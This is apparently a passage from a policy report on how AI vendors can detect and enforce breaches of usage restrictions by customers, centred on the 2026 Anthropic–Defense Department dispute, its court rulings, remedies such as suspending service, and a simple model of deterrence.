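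False and mistaken reports will probably be common. An analyst may see a search on 5,000 Americans without knowing that a court approved it, and someone passed over for promotion may invent a breach. If 60 people report suspected breaches in a year and only six are right, a vendor that treats every allegation as proof will be wrong 90% of the time. The notices should therefore state that an allegation is not a finding, and the vendor should keep the notices confidential. Investigators can dismiss many reports quickly by checking the usage log and the court order. The contract should not protect anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

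The channel would not give the vendor or the inspector general the power to stop an operation. This matters because commanders may also object that soldiers should not police a company's terms during a war. Service members can already take evidence of lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general without their commander's approval, so letting them report breaches of usage restrictions that DoD agreed to would be a modest change.

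DoD would probably find the monthly notice hardest to accept, because it gives a private company an early sign of trouble inside a classified program. DoD and the vendor could compromise by limiting notice to allegations that the investigator substantiates. The vendor would then hear months later, and might never hear about a case the investigator could not resolve, but it would still learn more than Anthropic could about the use of Claude Gov.

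## Acting on a breach: suspension, termination and the courts

A vendor with good evidence of a breach still has to make the customer stop. It can send a warning, slow or suspend the service, end the contract, claim damages or ask a court for an order. Most of these options work much better against a company than against the US government, which has legal powers that ordinary customers lack.

### A business customer

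Suppose an auditor finds that a data-analytics company has used a vendor's model to track 40 journalists, which its contract forbids. The vendor would usually begin with a written notice that names the broken term and gives the customer a fixed time, often 30 days, to fix the breach. This "notice and cure" procedure works well for a missing register entry but badly for surveillance, because nobody can undo the tracking and 30 days is long enough to move the project to another vendor. For serious breaches, the contract should let the vendor suspend service before any dispute is resolved.

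The vendor can also throttle the account. Cutting its limit from 50,000 requests a day to 500 would make a bulk search impractical but let the rest of the staff keep drafting emails. Suspension stops all use until the parties settle the dispute, and termination ends the relationship. A vendor that hosts the service can take any of these steps without going to court.

Damages are much less useful, because they compensate a party for what it lost. The analytics company paid its bills, so the vendor lost very little. The surveillance harmed the journalists, but they generally can't sue under a contract they didn't sign. The parties could agree in advance on a sum the breaching party would owe for each breach, but American courts won't enforce this if the sum is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

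A court order can cover things the vendor can't switch off, such as a copy of the model's weights or the files on the journalists. To get a permanent injunction, the vendor would have to show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money can't make up for it, that the balance of hardships favors an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. The first requirement is the hardest because the injury has to be the vendor's own, though damage to its reputation might qualify.

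### An ordinary federal contract

Tillipman explains that a federal contractor typically has to keep performing during a dispute and seek relief later, usually in the form of money. The rule sensibly prevents a shipyard from leaving a Navy destroyer half-repaired over a billing dispute. But it also means a vendor may have to keep supplying a model while it argues that the customer is misusing it.

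Under the Contract Disputes Act, the vendor first submits a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the vendor is accusing. For claims above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for a decision. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The surveillance can continue throughout the case, even if it takes 18 months. The vendor might then win nothing, because it still has to prove a financial loss.

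A contractor can also use a claim to request a ruling on what a contract term means. A ruling that a surveillance ban covers purchased location data would settle that question for the future, even if no money were awarded. But neither the board nor the court can normally order an agency to stop what it is doing.

A vendor could stop work anyway, arguing that the government's breach was serious enough to release it from its obligations. If a judge later disagreed, the vendor would be the party in default. Few companies would take that risk based on a few hundred classifier alerts.

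The government can leave far more easily because it may terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract at any time without accusing the vendor of anything. If DoD cancels a $60 million order after $20 million of work, it pays for that work and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest.

### An other transaction agreement

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to DoD's July 2025 agreements with the AI companies because they are other transaction agreements. According to Tillipman, dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies exist under such agreements only as far as the parties negotiated them. A vendor can therefore ask for a right to suspend service, which an ordinary federal contract would rarely include. If it doesn't ask, or DoD refuses, it may have no clear remedy.

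| Vendor's step | Business customer | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend during a dispute | Usually, if the terms allow it | Usually not | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Terminate for breach | Yes, often after notice | Possible but risky | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Claim money | In court, for its own losses | Through the disputes process | As the agreement provides |
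| Get an order to stop the use | Difficult | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

OpenAI says that, as with any contract, it could terminate its DoD agreement if the department violated the terms. The contract paragraphs it has published contain no termination right. Even a clear right would not undo a breach, since the forbidden use would already have happened by the time the vendor withdrew.

DoD might not let a vendor withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude during the Iran campaign. According to the report, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

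On a closed network, DoD might not need any special powers to keep using Claude after Anthropic ended the contract. Anthropic can't shut down a deployed copy, so the model would keep running until DoD removed it. Anthropic could argue that DoD was now using an unlicensed copy. But under federal law, a copyright owner can only claim money from the government for infringement, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights at all.

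OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to expect to rely more on commercial leverage than on legal rights. Tillipman quotes him telling staff that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### The ultimatum

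Anthropic's dispute with DoD is the best available test of a vendor's leverage, although it did not concern a breach. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and the government punished it for refusing. Anthropic never tried to prove in court that DoD had used Claude for either purpose.

On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to the account that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said DoD had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, DoD would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners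 and every other agency.

Hegseth also mentioned the opposite approach, using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work. It is much less clear whether it also lets the government remove usage restrictions from a product. DoD never invoked the act, so no court had to decide.

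The threat still matters to any vendor that plans to enforce a restriction by ending its contract. If the act does allow this, the government could respond to a termination notice by ordering the vendor to keep supplying the model. The threat also weakened DoD's case in California. Judge Rita Lin observed that invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, yet DoD labeled the company a danger days after the threat.

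Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as DoD. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which treated Anthropic as a security risk, and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government still required Anthropic to keep serving DoD for up to six months.

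The formal paperwork followed on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

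### The ruling in California

DoD had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation. The injunction did not require DoD to use Claude or stop the department from lawfully moving to other vendors.

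The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on August 27. The court gave four main grounds:

1. **Free speech.** The government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. DoD replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without any documented supply-chain concern, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric."
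2. **Due process.** Anthropic got no notice of the security allegations and no chance to answer them before the government acted. It could easily have corrected DoD's mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models.
3. **The statute.** The law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which open disagreement over a contract is not.
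4. **Reasons and procedure.** DoD produced its four-page risk memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The memo's author was Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, although DoD's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Nothing in the record discussed any milder measure.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also repeated that DoD was free to choose its AI vendors and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, so a vendor in the same position could win its case and still lose DoD's business.

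### The ruling in Washington

The second designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and the challenge to it went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the split rulings excluded Anthropic from DoD contracts but let it work with other agencies. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

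On September 25, 2026, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges hearing *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* upheld the designation.

| Issue | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why DoD acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
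| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |

The conflict stems partly from the different wording of the two laws. The 2018 law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that this language still implied ill intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade group's analysis that criticizes the ruling, the majority replied that Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its motives.

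The courts also stressed different facts. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its DoD usage policy. Both can be true, because a model's general training can make it refuse a request even if nobody has built a block for a particular contract term.

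Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's view, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that DoD considers unreasonable. If she is right about the consequences, the ruling is a serious problem for verification, because a vendor that can detect a breach and act on it would be easier to exclude than one that can do neither.

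Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

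The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

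Anthropic still had some leverage. DoD needed months to replace Claude, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials met Amodei about Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, had begun using it. A vendor with a clearly better model can get officials to talk to it even after their government has blacklisted it. But OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's post, so DoD did not have to accept Anthropic's terms to get a capable model.

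### Cutting off service during an operation

The military's best argument against enforcement is that a vendor could cut off access in the middle of an operation. Suppose a headquarters is using a model to sort incoming reports during a missile attack, and the vendor suspends the account because a classifier has flagged a breach of the surveillance restrictions. People could die, and the alert might be false. Even if the vendor never suspends an account, commanders have to plan for the possibility.

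This can be a problem even if the vendor has no bad motives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that the mere ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability added to the danger, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

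Anthropic could answer that it had no access to deployed models. OpenAI would have a harder time saying this, since it says it runs the safety stack around its models. By the military's own reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement should be more worrying than Anthropic's.

Withdrawing in phases would deal with much of the danger. Hegseth gave DoD up to six months to stop using Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. A contract could require 90 or 180 days' notice before service ends. But the breach can continue during the notice period, so an office tracking 40 journalists could keep tracking them for another three to six months.

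Suspending only the forbidden use is quicker. Microsoft did this in 2025, when it disabled some of the services it provided to Israel's defense ministry but continued its cybersecurity work. In a cloud deployment, a vendor could block one office's connection to a location database without affecting air defense. On a closed network, DoD would have to make the change itself, and an inspector general's auditor could confirm it.

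This should work reasonably well for a ban on domestic surveillance, since such surveillance rarely takes place during a battle. It works poorly for a ban on autonomous weapons, because the forbidden use may be the operation itself. For those cases, the contract could let a named commander override a suspension for 72 hours, provided the commander records the reason and notifies the inspector general. The military could then keep operating despite a false alarm, and there would be a record of who was responsible for any abuse.

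A vendor could also leave the current model in place and withhold the next one. That can't disrupt an operation in progress, but it takes months to have much effect.

These milder steps might also help a vendor in court. Both supply-chain laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A signed clause that limits suspension to one office would be an obvious measure to consider before excluding the whole company.

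### How much a penalty deters

Deterrence depends on what a customer expects a breach to cost. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the breach, *e* the chance that the vendor or someone else then enforces the term, and *L* the customer's loss if they do. The expected penalty is

*d* × *e* × *L*.

Suppose a forbidden project is worth $1 million to the customer. A customer that cares only about money will go ahead whenever the expected penalty is less than $1 million. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

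| Situation | *d* | *e* | *L* | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer with full logs | 50% | 80% | $10 million | $4 million |
| Same customer with no stored logs | 2% | 80% | $10 million | $160,000 |
| Agency with full logs, vendor afraid to act | 90% | 1% | $50 million | $450,000 |
| Agency that can switch vendors in a week | 90% | 80% | $500,000 | $360,000 |
| Agency with all three weaknesses | 2% | 1% | $500,000 | $100 |

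Only the first customer has a financial reason to obey. Because the three factors multiply, one that is near zero can keep the expected penalty low even when the others are high. In the second row, even certain enforcement would raise the expected penalty only to $200,000. In the third, a perfect detector would raise it to $500,000, so a vendor that spent another $5 million on monitoring would be wasting its money until it could act on the results.

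The size of the contract is a poor guide to *L*, because a customer that loses a $200 million contract also stops paying the $200 million. Its loss is the cost of switching plus any drop in performance with the next model. DoD has agreements with eight companies for classified networks, so its loss may be fairly small.

The chance of enforcement, *e*, depends on what enforcement would cost the vendor. Suppose a vendor that suspends DoD would lose $50 million in revenue and face a 20% chance of a blacklisting that costs $2 billion. Its expected cost would be $450 million. A company might accept that to keep its reputation or its best researchers, but DoD can reasonably guess that most would not. The treatment of Anthropic probably lowered *e* for every other vendor, even though a court found part of that treatment illegal.

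Financial cost is also the wrong measure of what deters many officials. An intelligence chief does not personally pay when DoD has to change vendors, but may care a lot about a newspaper story, a hearing in Congress or their own career. Officials can face some of these losses even if the vendor is unwilling to confront the government. Under federal law, an official who knowingly writes a material falsehood in an official register can face up to five years in prison, though prosecutors, who work for the same government, would have to be willing to bring the case.
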